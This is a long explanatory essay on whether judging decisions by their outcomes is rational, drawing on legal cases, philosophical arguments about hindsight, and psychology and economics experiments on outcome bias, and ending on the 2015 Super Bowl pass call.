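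Some invented figures illustrate how much the missing gun should have mattered. Suppose the jurors start out thinking that Sherrod was equally likely to have grabbed at his coat and to have reached into it slowly, and that 40% of drivers who grab at their coats during such a stop have a gun, compared with 5% of those who reach slowly. Then 60% of those who grab and 95% of those who reach slowly are unarmed. Learning that Sherrod was unarmed would raise the probability of a slow reach from 50% to 61%, which is useful but leaves considerable doubt. If the police had found a gun, the probability of a grab would have risen from 50% to 89%. On these figures, a gun would have helped Berry much more than its absence hurt him. Cummings noticed that the majority's rule would also exclude evidence of a gun, and predicted "havoc" the first time an officer tried to prove that a suspect was armed.

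Even if the missing gun leads jurors to doubt Berry's account, it doesn't show that he lied. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin explains that an outcome may cast doubt on a witness's perception, memory, sincerity or ability to describe what happened. Berry could have honestly mistaken a slow reach for a grab, and jurors would then have to ask whether a reasonable officer might have made the same mistake.

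The absence of a gun also has no bearing on how much danger justifies shooting. If the jurors were already sure that Sherrod had grabbed at his coat, and knew everything else Berry had seen and heard, the contents of the coat would not help them decide whether Berry was justified in shooting. Judge Flaum, another of the dissenters, agreed that the evidence was relevant but thought it likely to provoke an emotional verdict. He would have excluded it if the defence had objected on that ground at the trial.

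Most courts have followed the Seventh Circuit in lawsuits against the police. But *Hindsight Evidence* points out that American courts have for over a century admitted the same kind of evidence when someone charged with homicide claims self-defence. In a 1950 case, a morgue attendant had found an open penknife in the dead man's pocket. The court accepted that the defendant's claim depended on how the man had appeared to behave, not on any hidden plan. But the knife was still relevant, because a man who planned to attack was more likely to have behaved as if he were about to. Wittlin attributes the different treatment of police cases to judges' deference towards officers, and sides with Cummings.

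### Where the inference stops

An outcome can't reveal what the decision maker knew if they had no way of knowing it. A die that lands on six ten times in a row is almost certainly loaded, but someone who bet on the first roll without having seen the die before couldn't have known that. Similarly, if group 1 had no chance to see a private ball, its belief stays at 50% whatever the colour of the public ball.

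An evaluator can't always tell which situation they are in. *Hindsight Evidence* discusses a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for a Saturday that stays dry. If the weather behaved in a way that no meteorologist of the time could have understood, a good forecaster was no more likely than a bad one to get it right, so the dry day is irrelevant. An evaluator who doesn't know why it stayed dry can count the dry day against the forecaster, but only slightly, because one in five such forecasts is followed by a dry day even when the odds are exactly right.

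Sanchirico's two steps may also fail to connect if the decision maker's knowledge affects the outcome. Group 1 can't change what is in the urn, but a manufacturer that discovers a fault can repair it. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 oven designs are dangerous and that testing reveals the danger in 300 of them. One in ten dangerous designs leads to an explosion, and safe designs never do. If the manufacturers sell everything unchanged, 30 of the 40 explosions will involve a danger the manufacturer knew about. An explosion then raises the probability that the manufacturer knew of a danger from 30% to 75%. But if they make 270 of the 300 designs safe before selling them, known dangers will lead to 3 explosions and unnoticed ones to 10. An explosion then lowers that probability from 30% to 23%.

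Jurors in a real lawsuit would probably know whether the company had altered its design. Of the 730 designs sold unchanged, only 30, or about 4%, came from a company that knew of a danger. For jurors who start from that figure, an explosion raises the probability that the company knew to 23%. The explosion is evidence that the company knew, provided the jurors have already accounted for the fact that most companies remove the dangers they know about.

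The outcome also stops being useful as evidence of what the decision maker knew once the evaluator has a full record of it. If group 2 watches a recording of the private draw, the recording *screens off* the public draw, meaning that the public draw adds no further evidence of what group 1 saw. Similarly, a clear video of Sherrod's hand would have largely screened off the contents of his coat.

A record of what the decision maker knew makes the outcome redundant as evidence only if the evaluator can trust that the record is complete. If a company's files report 10,000 tests without a failure and an oven explodes in its first week of use, jurors may reasonably wonder whether some pages are missing. According to Hedden, even an evaluator with every page may learn something from the explosion, because someone can have all the evidence and still be unsure what it supports.

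## Can an outcome still be evidence when the evaluator has all the facts?

A father who manages his children's savings bets half of the money on black at roulette, and the children's mother asks a court to remove him as custodian. Wittlin uses this case in *Hindsight Evidence* to show when outcomes stop being evidence. The court knows what he did and that he had a 52.6% chance of losing the money, because 20 of the 38 pockets on an American wheel are not black. Whether he won or lost therefore doesn't help the court decide whether the bet was prudent.

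People who call outcomes irrelevant are right about cases like this one, because what the court already knows screens off the outcome. Let F stand for everything the decision maker knew and every step of their reasoning, and let O stand for the outcome. F screens off O when

P(bad decision | F and O) = P(bad decision | F),

where the vertical bar means "given". An evaluator who has F and can assess it perfectly already knows whether the decision was bad. The probability on the right is then either 0 or 1, and no further evidence can change it.

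An evaluator can fall short of this in two ways. The jurors in the exploding oven case didn't have all of F, because they had never seen the company's tests. But someone who has seen every test may still be unsure what the results show as a whole.

### Facts and standards

Wittlin explains the roulette case by dividing the jurors' work into finding out what happened and then applying a standard to it. Whether a police officer smelled burnt marijuana as he walked up to a car is a question of fact, and finding some in the car makes it more likely that he did. How much risk a father may take with his children's money is a standard, which jurors get from their own values and the norms of their community. The wheel is equally likely to stop on black whichever standard they choose, so the outcome's likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

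The question of whether the decision maker judged the size of the risk reasonably lies between the two. The father could read the odds off the wheel, but most people have to estimate them from what they see. Wittlin thinks this question can be of either kind, depending on what the jurors are trying to do. If they are deciding for themselves what a reasonable person should gather from the circumstances, they are setting a standard, and the outcome can't help them. But they may be trying to discover what a reasonable person on the scene would have perceived, which is hard to imagine from a courtroom. The outcome can then be evidence, because reasonable people perceive danger more accurately than unreasonable ones.

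In her example, a woman charged with assault says she could tell from a man's face and posture that he was about to stab her. Learning that he had a knife may help the jurors even if they have a photograph of that moment, because someone standing in front of him might have read his posture better than they can from the picture.

Wittlin expects judges to leave this question to the jurors' own judgment in ordinary negligence cases. In cases involving doctors, engineers and other professionals, courts already hear experts on what a competent member of the profession would do, so they treat the question as one of fact. She thinks outcomes can usually help answer it.

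### Unsure what the evidence supports

The photograph shows the jurors much of what the woman saw, but they lack her ability to interpret it. Hedden bases a second defence of hindsight on this kind of difficulty. Unlike his first, it applies even when the evaluator has all the decision maker's evidence.

The clearest case comes from logic. Someone has a set of true premises and knows that they either prove or disprove a claim. Working out which would take a Fields Medal-level mathematician, so the person gives up. If they then learn that the claim is true, they should conclude that the premises prove it, even though they have no new premises.

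In Hedden's next case, an evaluator has raw data on exposure to a chemical and a rare cancer, and tries to calculate an exposed person's risk. For one step, the evaluator can't remember which of two versions of a formula is right. One version gives a probability of cancer of 0.999 and the other gives 0.001. The evaluator thinks the two are equally likely to be right and so estimates the risk at 50%, and the person then gets the cancer.

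The diagnosis is 999 times as likely if the first version is right, so by Bayes' rule it raises the probability of that version from 50% to 99.9%. Someone who had given that version only a 1% chance would end up at 91%.

An outcome can still be evidence for an evaluator who has all the facts but is unsure what risk they implied, and it is stronger evidence when the plausible estimates differ more. Suppose a hospital board has every scan and note that a bypass surgeon had, but its statisticians can't agree whether these implied an 8% or a 24% risk of death. If the board considers both figures equally likely, its expected risk is 16%. A death raises the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 75% and the expected risk to 20%. If the two figures were 8% and 12%, a death would raise the expected risk only from 10% to 10.4%.

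Hedden also has a general argument, which rests on a symmetry in probability. If learning B makes A more likely, then learning A makes B more likely, because both amount to

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

If a trustworthy statistician tells the evaluator that the first formula is right, the evaluator should become much more confident that the exposed person will get cancer. Philosophers call such advice *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about what one's evidence supports. According to Hedden, most theorists accept that people should often respond to it. By the symmetry, anyone who accepts this must also accept that learning the person got cancer makes the first formula more likely to be right.

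Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, reaches the same conclusion by treating ideal reasoning as an expert. In his example, a fan has read everything about whether a fictional basketball star will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami, and decides that the evidence favours Cleveland. The player chooses Miami. Bronfman stipulates that the fan knows exactly what the evidence was and is unsure only of what it supported. If an expert with the same evidence had expected Miami, the fan should have been more confident of Miami too, and ideal reasoning deserves at least as much trust as an expert. So a move to Miami was more likely if ideal reasoning favoured Miami than if it didn't. The move is therefore some evidence that ideal reasoning favoured Miami and that the fan misjudged the evidence.

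The fan may remain confident of having reasoned well, but should be less confident than before, even if the evidence was misleading. Bronfman illustrates this with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Ten heads in a row are possible with the fair coin, but they are 1,024 times as likely with the two-headed coin, so they count against having the fair one. A person who began 99.99% sure of having the fair coin should be about 91% sure after seeing them.

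Bronfman allows for exceptions in which a belief affects whether it comes true. For example, the passengers on a sinking ship may all have the same evidence about whether the only liferaft will reach the shore, which is less likely if it is crowded. If the evidence supports confidence in the raft, most of them will climb in and make it less safe. If this effect is strong enough, a safe arrival would be evidence that confidence in the raft was unjustified. The same problem can arise in judging an investment, because a sound case for buying may attract enough buyers to make it a bad investment.

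### Would a perfect reasoner need the outcome?

A perfect reasoner might never be unsure which formula was right. People can plausibly work out what a body of data supports by thought alone, as they can a theorem, and a perfect reasoner would presumably get the answer right. Standard Bayesian models build in part of this assumption by giving every logical truth a probability of 1. If the full assumption is correct, Hedden's second argument applies only to people who are not ideally rational.

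Hedden calls this a powerful objection but thinks it is mistaken. Even an evaluator with perfect logic may not know how to weigh a simple hypothesis against a more complicated one that fits the data better. Hedden suggests that outcomes can help here too, because if a way of weighing hypotheses keeps picking the true ones, that is some evidence that it is a good one.

He also borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A perfect reasoner proves a theorem and then learns that her coffee contained a drug. The drug causes subtle errors of logic in 99% of people, without their noticing, and doesn't affect the other 1%. Her proof is flawless, but it would be unreasonable for her to assume that she is in the 1%, so she should be less than certain of the theorem. Dorst (2018) likewise argues in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* that rational people are often uncertain what opinions they should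 have.

Hedden admits that he has no conclusive argument. But the dispute matters little for real courts and boards, whose members are not perfect reasoners. If hindsight is irrational only by the standard of a perfect reasoner, it is no worse a failing than not knowing every theorem of mathematics.

The difficulty of the reasoning matters more when the evaluator has to judge a decision. An outcome may show what the evidence supported without showing that the decision maker should have realised it. If only a Fields medallist could have seen that a factory's data proved a chemical dangerous, the manager who missed it did nothing wrong, but if the right formula was in standard textbooks, the manager's statistician should have used it. So the evaluator still has to ask what a competent person would have concluded from the data.

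Bronfman thinks the critic should also be modest. A critic who condemns someone's reasoning largely because of how things turned out might have reasoned the same way beforehand. It is fairer to admit this and say that the outcome has helped reveal a better way to reason.

### Judging one's own past opinion

Evaluators sometimes have to judge their own decisions, and may not remember exactly what they thought. In a typical experiment, people estimate how likely an event is, learn later whether it happened, and then try to recall their estimate. When the event happened, they recall, on average, a higher estimate than they gave. Someone who first said 60% might later recall 70%.

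In the blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (2024), Dorst argues that rational people should often make a shift of this kind. He asks readers to guess how confident his brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. They might say 60%. When he reveals that he does, they should raise their guess, perhaps to 80% or 90%, because his brother probably knows. Dorst thinks people can also be unsure of their own earlier opinions. Someone who said 75% about a political question can't be certain that the number captured exactly how confident they were, though they can be certain that they gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

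His result uses the following symbols.

- *e* is the claim that turned out to be true.
- P(e) is the probability the forecaster gave to e at the time. Because the forecaster is unsure exactly what it was, Dorst treats it as an unknown quantity, like a stranger's height.
- E(P(e)) is the forecaster's original estimate of that quantity. It is the average of the values it might have, weighted by how probable each one is.
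- E(P(e) | e) is the forecaster's estimate of the same quantity after learning that e is true.
- 1ₑ equals 1 if e is true and 0 if it is false.
- Cov[P(e), 1ₑ] is the covariance of P(e) with the truth of e. It is positive if the forecaster expects P(e) to be higher, on average, when e is true than when it is false.

Dorst's theorem is that

E(P(e) | e) > E(P(e)) if and only if Cov[P(e), 1ₑ] > 0.

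The proof starts from the definition of covariance:

Cov[P(e), 1ₑ] = E(P(e) × 1ₑ) − E(P(e)) × E(1ₑ).

Let p be the probability that the forecaster actually gave to e, and assume it was above zero. Since 1ₑ is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, E(1ₑ) is just p. The product P(e) × 1ₑ is 0 whenever e is false and P(e) whenever e is true, so its expectation is p × E(P(e) | e). Putting these into the definition gives

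Cov[P(e), 1ₑ] = p × [E(P(e) | e) − E(P(e))].

The expression in square brackets is the hindsight shift. It equals the covariance divided by p, and since p is positive, it has the same sign as the covariance.

The same proof works for any unknown quantity. Replacing P(e) with group 1's opinion in the urn experiment gives the increase of 6.25 percentage points calculated in the previous section.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that their opinion was 30%, 60% or 90%, and trusts each figure to be accurate. In 300 such cases, 100 for each opinion, the event should happen 30 + 60 + 90 = 180 times. The average opinion in those 180 cases is

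(30 × 30% + 60 × 60% + 90 × 90%) / 180 = 70%.

The forecaster's estimate should therefore rise from 60% to 70% if the event happens. But few people are that unsure of what they thought. If the possible opinions were 50%, 60% and 70%, the estimate should rise only to about 61%.

The shift disappears if the forecaster knows exactly what their opinion was, as the father at the roulette table would. It also disappears if they think their opinion was unrelated to the truth, and it reverses if they think they tend to be wrong. Dorst believes only a fool would be completely certain of their exact opinion on most real questions, or think their own judgment worthless.

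*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes Dorst's related claim that people can rationally predict the direction their beliefs will change. The hindsight result doesn't depend on that claim. The forecaster who was torn between 30%, 60% and 90% should raise the estimate to 70% if the event happens and lower it to 45% if it doesn't. Since the event has a 60% chance of happening, the average revised estimate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%, the same as the original estimate.

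### When the forecast is on paper

A commenter on Dorst's post imagined someone who predicted in 2022 who would be the next American president and was later asked what they had predicted. The commenter thought the only correct answer was to repeat the earlier probabilities. A forecaster who let the election result influence the answer would look more accurate than they had been, and nobody could judge how good their forecasts were.

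Dorst replied that his result was a theorem, so anyone who rejected the conclusion had to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks critics usually do this by assuming that people know exactly what they used to think, which is a radical idealisation. He added that the shift exaggerates someone's foresight only if their first answer accurately reported their opinion. Another commenter saw no reason to believe in a real opinion hidden behind an honest answer. The commenter pointed out that learning the right answers after an exam doesn't entitle students to say they really knew them at the time.

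The first commenter is right about the number. If a forecaster wrote down 60% and still has the note, the number is a known constant. A constant has zero covariance with everything, so by Dorst's theorem the forecaster's estimate of that number should not change. The written number is also the one to score, because it is the one other people could rely on.

Dorst's argument applies instead to the opinion that the number was meant to express, which may differ from the number itself. An investor who writes down a 60% chance of success, then accepts a bet that makes sense only if the chance is above 80%, was probably more than 60% confident. Without some sign of this kind, it is hard to see what a hidden opinion would consist of, and the second commenter's doubt seems reasonable.

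Hedden's second argument holds even if the written number perfectly reported the decision-maker's estimate. If a surgeon's notes put the risk of death at 8%, the patient's death can't change what the surgeon wrote, but it can still lead the hospital board to think that the scans supported a higher figure.

Sanchirico, who rejected hindsight about one's own earlier judgment, described the case against it as "unassailable" in theory as well as in experiments.

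He is certainly right if people can reconstruct their earlier view exactly, or if an experimenter has told them to disregard the outcome. But someone who never considered the question before hearing the answer may not know what they would have thought, just as Sanchirico's jurors couldn't know what the manufacturer had been thinking. For a person who trusts their own judgment, the correct answer is a clue to what their view would have been.

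### The size of the shift

Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that almost every piece of evidence is partly evidence about what one should think in light of one's evidence. Elmitt (2026) argues that one can accept this observation without giving up the classical Bayesian rules. The worry is that if higher-order evidence makes the rules fail, and almost all evidence is higher-order, then the rules fail almost everywhere. Elmitt replies that this conclusion confuses two kinds of higher-order evidence. If Elmitt is right, an evaluator can still use Bayes' rule to learn about the evidence from an outcome.

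Hughes accepts in *Evidence and Bias* that hindsight can sometimes be rational, but he points out that people may systematically overestimate what an outcome reveals about the earlier evidence. He suggests suspending judgment on whether people are as irrational as many psychologists believe.

Hedden and Dorst both concede that people may revise their judgments too much after learning an outcome, and Bronfman doesn't try to measure how strong the evidence is. Their arguments give an evaluator who has all the facts a reason to revise their judgment in the direction of the outcome, but how much they should revise it depends on how unsure they were beforehand.

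The evaluator from the first section put the risk of the bypass at 10% before hearing that the man had died and at 40% afterwards. Suppose the evaluator had the complete file and was unsure only what risk it supported. The jump to 40% would be right if the evaluator had previously thought there was a 1 in 13 chance that the file supported a risk of 70% and a 12 in 13 chance that it supported a risk of 5%. If the evaluator had instead thought 5% and 15% equally likely, the death should have raised the estimate only from 10% to 12.5%.

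## Do people give outcomes the weight they deserve?

When evaluators think worse of a decision because it failed, they may be updating correctly, showing a bias, or both. An experimenter can separate the two by making sure nothing about the decision is hidden from evaluators, then checking whether the outcome still affects their judgment. If they are only updating correctly, the outcome will have no effect.

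Many studies of judgment by outcomes don't establish how much weight the outcomes deserve. Baron and Hershey mention one from 1984, in which managers counted good results among their criteria for judging other managers' decisions. That is reasonable if the other managers knew things that their judges did not.

### Students, surgeons and roulette

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 University of Pennsylvania students rated 15 medical decisions, including the bypass, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The researchers asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed only in the outcome. Each student rated both cases in every pair, which were placed far apart in the questionnaire.

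On average, the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it succeeded. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in the rest. Their average rating of the physician's decision to do the bypass was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Having the same students rate both versions probably reduced the effect, because many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

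Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Readers of a medical case can imagine details that the text leaves out, so another experiment used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated the decisions from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. His decision was rated 7.5 on average if he gambled and won, and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. If he took the $200, the result of the gamble he turned down still affected the rating, which averaged 15.1 when he would have lost and 9.3 when he would have won. Across all the accepted gambles, winning raised the rating by 9.9 points, about a sixth of the scale. Careful thinking can't affect where a fair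 wheel stops, so winning should not have changed the ratings.

In their last experiment, the decision with the worse result was the better one. The 111 participants, students in Baron's decision-making class, imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both. Each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black ones, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is a mistake after a red card, because that card suggests the mystery deck has more red than black, but it is sensible after a black card.

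Instead, the students' opinions tended to change with whether their classmate won. Of the 29 whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Only a few students mentioned that the first card could have taught the classmate something about the mystery deck. Most seem to have missed that the result gave information about the deck, and many treated it as evidence about the classmate's judgment, which it was not.

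### The bypass patient again

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version and had to correctly answer questions about the death rate, the result and who had made the decision before continuing. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. They rated the patient's decision 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure.

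These differences are 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in 1988. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. The increase may come partly from the new design, in which nobody had an earlier rating to repeat.

The replication differed from the original in one important way. Participants rated how far they should take the outcome into account, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average was above 4 in every group. Only 44 of the 705 who finished the survey answered 1 or 2, and even they rated successes 0.75 points higher than failures.

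In 1988, Baron and Hershey reported that most people they asked agreed that outcomes were irrelevant but still let outcomes affect their ratings. Few of the participants in 2023 agreed that outcomes were irrelevant. Their belief that outcomes matter doesn't justify the difference in their ratings, since the text had already given them the odds. But it does remove one argument for calling the effect a bias, which is that people disown it when they reflect. Some may have understood "the outcome" to include the possible results that anyone should consider before operating. When Aiyer and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings, only about one in six mentioned the outcome.

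### Did readers believe they had all the facts?

Sanchirico doubts that Baron and Hershey removed all the hidden information. Readers knew the death rate for patients in general, but they may have imagined that the physician also had information about this particular patient and the medical training to interpret it. The death would then be some evidence that the physician had missed a warning sign. Sanchirico also thinks many of the students in the card experiment didn't understand the relevant probability theory. They might have assumed that the classmate did, in which case their own confusion would have made it rational to judge the classmate by results.

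He appears to accept the controls in the roulette experiment, but suspects that people used "good decision" partly to mean one that turned out well.

Baron and Hershey anticipated the point about medical knowledge, so they included cases in which the patient decided. Readers would not assume that a patient has medical training. If assumed expertise caused the whole effect, the effect should disappear in these cases, but it only shrinks.

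| Surgery cases | Effect when the physician decides | Effect when the patient decides | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, first experiment (−3 to 3) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 1988, second experiment (−30 to 30) | 4.97 | 4.15 | 84% |
| 2023 replication (−3 to 3) | 1.36 | 0.86 | 63% |

On these figures, imagined medical expertise might account for up to two-fifths of the effect. The comparison isn't perfect, because patients also have private information, such as how much their chest hurts when they climb stairs. On the other hand, readers may be more forgiving of a man who risks his own life, in which case even the part of the effect that disappears isn't due to updating.

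Baron and Hershey gave their most explicit instructions in a further experiment with 29 people. They told participants that the physician knew only what was in the text, that nobody could have found out more, and that someone else performed the operation. They also discarded ratings from anyone who thought outcomes should count. Successful decisions still scored 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale, a difference of about 5% of the scale, compared with 12% in the first experiment. Either the clearer instructions or the discarded ratings could explain the smaller difference.

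These participants also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and rated successful physicians 3.4 points higher. This helps to answer Sanchirico's worry about language. People might call a decision "bad" when they mean only that it turned out badly, but they are unlikely to mean only that when they predict that a physician will be less competent in future.

Baron and Hershey concede that some readers may not have believed what they were told about the physician's knowledge, but they would still call the resulting judgment biased unless the reader had a good reason for disbelief. That seems fair for a printed case, whose author has nothing to hide. But a juror may have a good reason to doubt a defendant who says "I knew nothing more", because the defendant may be hiding something.

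### What counts as evidence of bias

Hershey and Baron applied the same standard to other people's research in 1992. Lipshitz responded in 1995 by accusing them of affirming the consequent. They replied in the same journal that year and, according to Sanchirico, repeated their earlier point about better-informed decision makers.

Lipshitz is right that an evaluator can't conclude that a decision was probably bad just because it failed and bad decisions usually fail. If 70% of bad decisions fail and 70% of good ones do too, a failure is no evidence at all. But Hershey and Baron need only the weaker claim that a failure can be some evidence of a bad decision. If only 35% of good decisions fail, a failure doubles the odds that the decision was bad, so it isn't a mistake to think somewhat less of it.

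Lipshitz also argues that psychologists needn't settle the question of bias first. That is true for research into how people judge, but we won't learn from it whether they judge well.

More recently, philosophers have had the same dispute. Hedden thinks that hindsight is often rational and that psychologists have seen a fallacy where there is none. Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, reduces Hedden's main insights to two principles and argues that psychologists often recognise them already, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases.

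Baron and Hershey's paper is a good example of what Gerken has in mind, because they identified the rational use of outcomes and then designed cases to exclude it. They say that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had also excluded it in his original hindsight experiments of 1975. His participants read a passage about, for instance, a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned how it ended and then estimated what people who had read the same passage without the ending would have predicted.

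However, giving everyone the same facts rules out only one of Hedden's two arguments. Someone who has read the whole passage about the war may still be unsure which side the facts favoured, and learning who won gives them a clue. In the bypass case, readers are told the risk is 8%, so they have much less to be unsure about. Gerken's reply therefore seems stronger for experiments on outcome bias than for those on hindsight bias.

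In *Decomposing Hindsight Bias*, Kelman, Fallas and Folger (1998) found that participants who could readily calculate the probability of an event did not revise it after learning the result. Participants revised it only when they couldn't assess the odds beforehand, or when they learned that the result came from something they couldn't perceive, such as a loaded die, rather than from chance. Someone updating rationally would do the same, and Kelman and colleagues conclude that this form of hindsight may often be rational.

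Their finding makes people's judgments in the roulette experiment harder to excuse. If people don't revise known odds after seeing the wheel spin, revised odds can't explain why they think less of the man who lost. They apparently think less of him even though they know he had an 80% chance of winning.

### Judgments with money at stake

People lose no money by answering a questionnaire carelessly, so economists have tested whether the effect persists when people's judgments affect real earnings. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, paired 266 students at two American universities as workers and evaluators. The evaluator won $6 if a simulated six-sided die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and the worker, who had $13, could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She then saw how many the worker had bought. She could reduce the worker's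 earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar of the reduction.

In the basic version, the evaluator also saw whether she had won before deciding on the punishment. The die roll added nothing to what she already knew about the worker's effort, so its likelihood ratio was exactly 1. But after allowing for effort, evaluators who won punished the worker by 67 cents less than those who lost. Each number the worker bought reduced the punishment by 36 cents, so a lucky roll reduced it by almost as much as buying two extra numbers.

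Seeing how luck turned out may also have distracted evaluators from effort. Each number bought reduced the punishment by 36 cents when evaluators knew the result, and by 57 cents when other evaluators had to choose the punishment before learning it. The difference was marginally significant (p = 0.08).

An evaluator who has just missed out on $6 might punish the worker out of disappointment. To test this, Brownback and Kuhn also recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the roll and could spend their own small endowment to punish a worker. Each number bought reduced their punishments by 20 cents and a winning roll reduced them by 28 cents, so disappointment can't be the whole explanation.

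They then tested whether luck changes what people believe about the worker. Another 100 outsiders saw how many numbers a worker had bought in one round and whether the evaluator had won. They earned a dollar if they guessed, to within a tenth, the average number the worker had bought over all 13 rounds. Each number bought in the round they saw raised their guess by 0.46. A win raised it by 0.16, though winning should have made no difference.

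These guesses are the most direct evidence that people draw false conclusions from luck, because the outsiders were paid to be accurate and had no reason to reward or punish anyone. But the results suggest that this false belief explains only about a quarter of the effect of winning on punishment. If outsiders had punished workers only according to how hard they thought each one usually worked, a win should have reduced the punishment by about (0.16 / 0.46) × 20 cents, or 7 cents. It reduced the punishment by 28 cents. The comparison is rough, since different people made the guesses and chose the punishments.

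Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, found a similar effect even when the outcome made no difference to anyone. In their main experiment, with 304 students, a decision maker chose between a sure payment and a lottery on an evaluator's behalf, for example between $9 and a 25% chance of $30. The experimenter then threw a four-sided die in front of everybody to show whether the lottery paid off, even if the decision maker had chosen the sure payment. The evaluator could then divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the decision maker and a randomly chosen third person.

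When the decision maker took the sure payment, the die roll didn't affect the evaluator's earnings. Yet evaluators gave the decision maker $1.67 less when the lottery would have won than when it would have lost. They also rewarded better choices, giving about 49 cents more for each extra dollar of expected value. At that rate, the die roll changed the reward by as much as a $3.40 difference in expected value would have.

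The evaluators gave the third person more when they gave the decision maker less, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the smaller payments. When Gurdal and colleagues repeated the experiment with evaluators paying from their own money, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. It was $1.07 when each dollar given cost the evaluator 33 cents, and $0.79 when it cost a full dollar.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that evaluators respond as if they were in a more familiar situation, where they can't see how much effort someone put into a choice but the result is a clue. This fits Baron and Hershey's view that people overextend a useful rule of thumb. If so, the habit may have a rational origin, even though the die roll gave these evaluators no evidence about the decision. Evaluators can also pay someone less without believing that they decided badly, so the amounts in these experiments don't directly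 measure beliefs.

### Seeing how the decision was made

Evaluators who update rationally should also give the result less weight the more they can see of how someone reached the decision, even if they can't see all of it.

Two accounting experiments support this. Fisher et al. had people appraise how well someone else had predicted bankruptcies. Knowing the outcomes affected the appraisals, but less when the evaluators could observe how the person had made the predictions. Brown et al. studied capital budgeting, where managers choose a company's long-term investments. The outcome had less effect on evaluators who had earlier been involved in the decision process. The effect also depended on how far the reported outcome implied that the manager was responsible for anticipating it. This is sensible, because an outcome that no manager could have anticipated is weak evidence of how well this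 one prepared.

A Bayesian would expect both results, but they have other possible explanations. An evaluator who took part in a decision has something to defend when it fails. Showing evaluators someone's reasoning may also just direct their attention to it. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others, who reduced outcome bias by making decision makers' intentions more prominent before asking for a judgment. Baron and Hershey found some evidence that outcomes can also affect how people weigh the reasoning. After a physician's decision failed, readers gave more weight to the arguments against it, such as the risk of death, but not when the patient had made the decision.

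### How much can updating explain?

Rational updating can explain essentially none of the effect in the experiments with dice and roulette wheels, because the result of a fair roll or spin is not evidence about the person who bet on it. For the bypass case, where readers may have imagined hidden information, we can roughly estimate how much of the effect it explains.

On the 1988 scale, 2 means "correct, all things considered" and −2 means "incorrect, all things considered". If a reader's rating is the average of these two scores, weighted by how probable the reader thinks each verdict is, the 1.36-point gap in the replication means that readers thought the physician's decision 34 percentage points more likely to be incorrect if the man died than if he lived.

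Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that the decision was bad and is certain that the physician had hidden information. If patients are three times as likely to die after a bad decision than after a good one, and 8% die overall, a death should raise that probability to 25% and survival should lower it to about 9%. The ratings should differ by 0.65 points, about half of the actual gap of 1.36. If the reader sees only a one in four chance that the physician had hidden information, the ratings should differ by 0.16 points, about an eighth of the actual gap. To justify the whole gap, a reader would have to be certain of the hidden information and believe that about 33% of patients die after bad decisions and 5% after good ones.

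These figures depend on invented starting points, and a reader with a lower opinion of physicians could justify a larger gap. But the readers had been told the odds, and their ratings would be justified only if they firmly disbelieved them and the likelihood ratio was high. Updating on imagined information probably explains less than half of the effect in the bypass case.

Rational adjustment could account for much more of the effect of outcomes outside the laboratory, because a hospital board or a jury lacks information. Almost all of these experiments used outcomes that deserved no weight, so they can't show how far people go wrong with outcomes that deserve some. Sanchirico raises the possibility that people adjust too little for what an outcome reveals, and that their irrational response to the outcome happens to make up the difference. If so, curing a juror of the bias might make the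 verdict worse. People can make both mistakes at once, as the students did when they ignored what a red card revealed about the mystery deck but gave their classmate credit for drawing it.

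## When does learning from a result become a mistake?

With 26 seconds left in the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, the Seattle Seahawks were four points behind the New England Patriots and one yard from the goal line. They had three attempts to get the ball across and take the lead. Almost everyone expected their coach, Pete Carroll, to give the ball to Marshawn Lynch, one of the best runners in the league. Carroll called for a pass instead. Malcolm Butler of the Patriots intercepted it, and Seattle lost.

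Near the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, Seattle coach Pete Carroll chose a pass play that was intercepted, and several newspapers described it as the worst call in Super Bowl history. Duke (2018), in *Thinking in Bets*, uses it as her main example of resulting, or equating the quality of a decision with the quality of its outcome. She thinks the headlines would have called the pass brilliant if it had scored. When Duke played poker for a living, more experienced players warned her not to change her strategy just because a few hands went badly.

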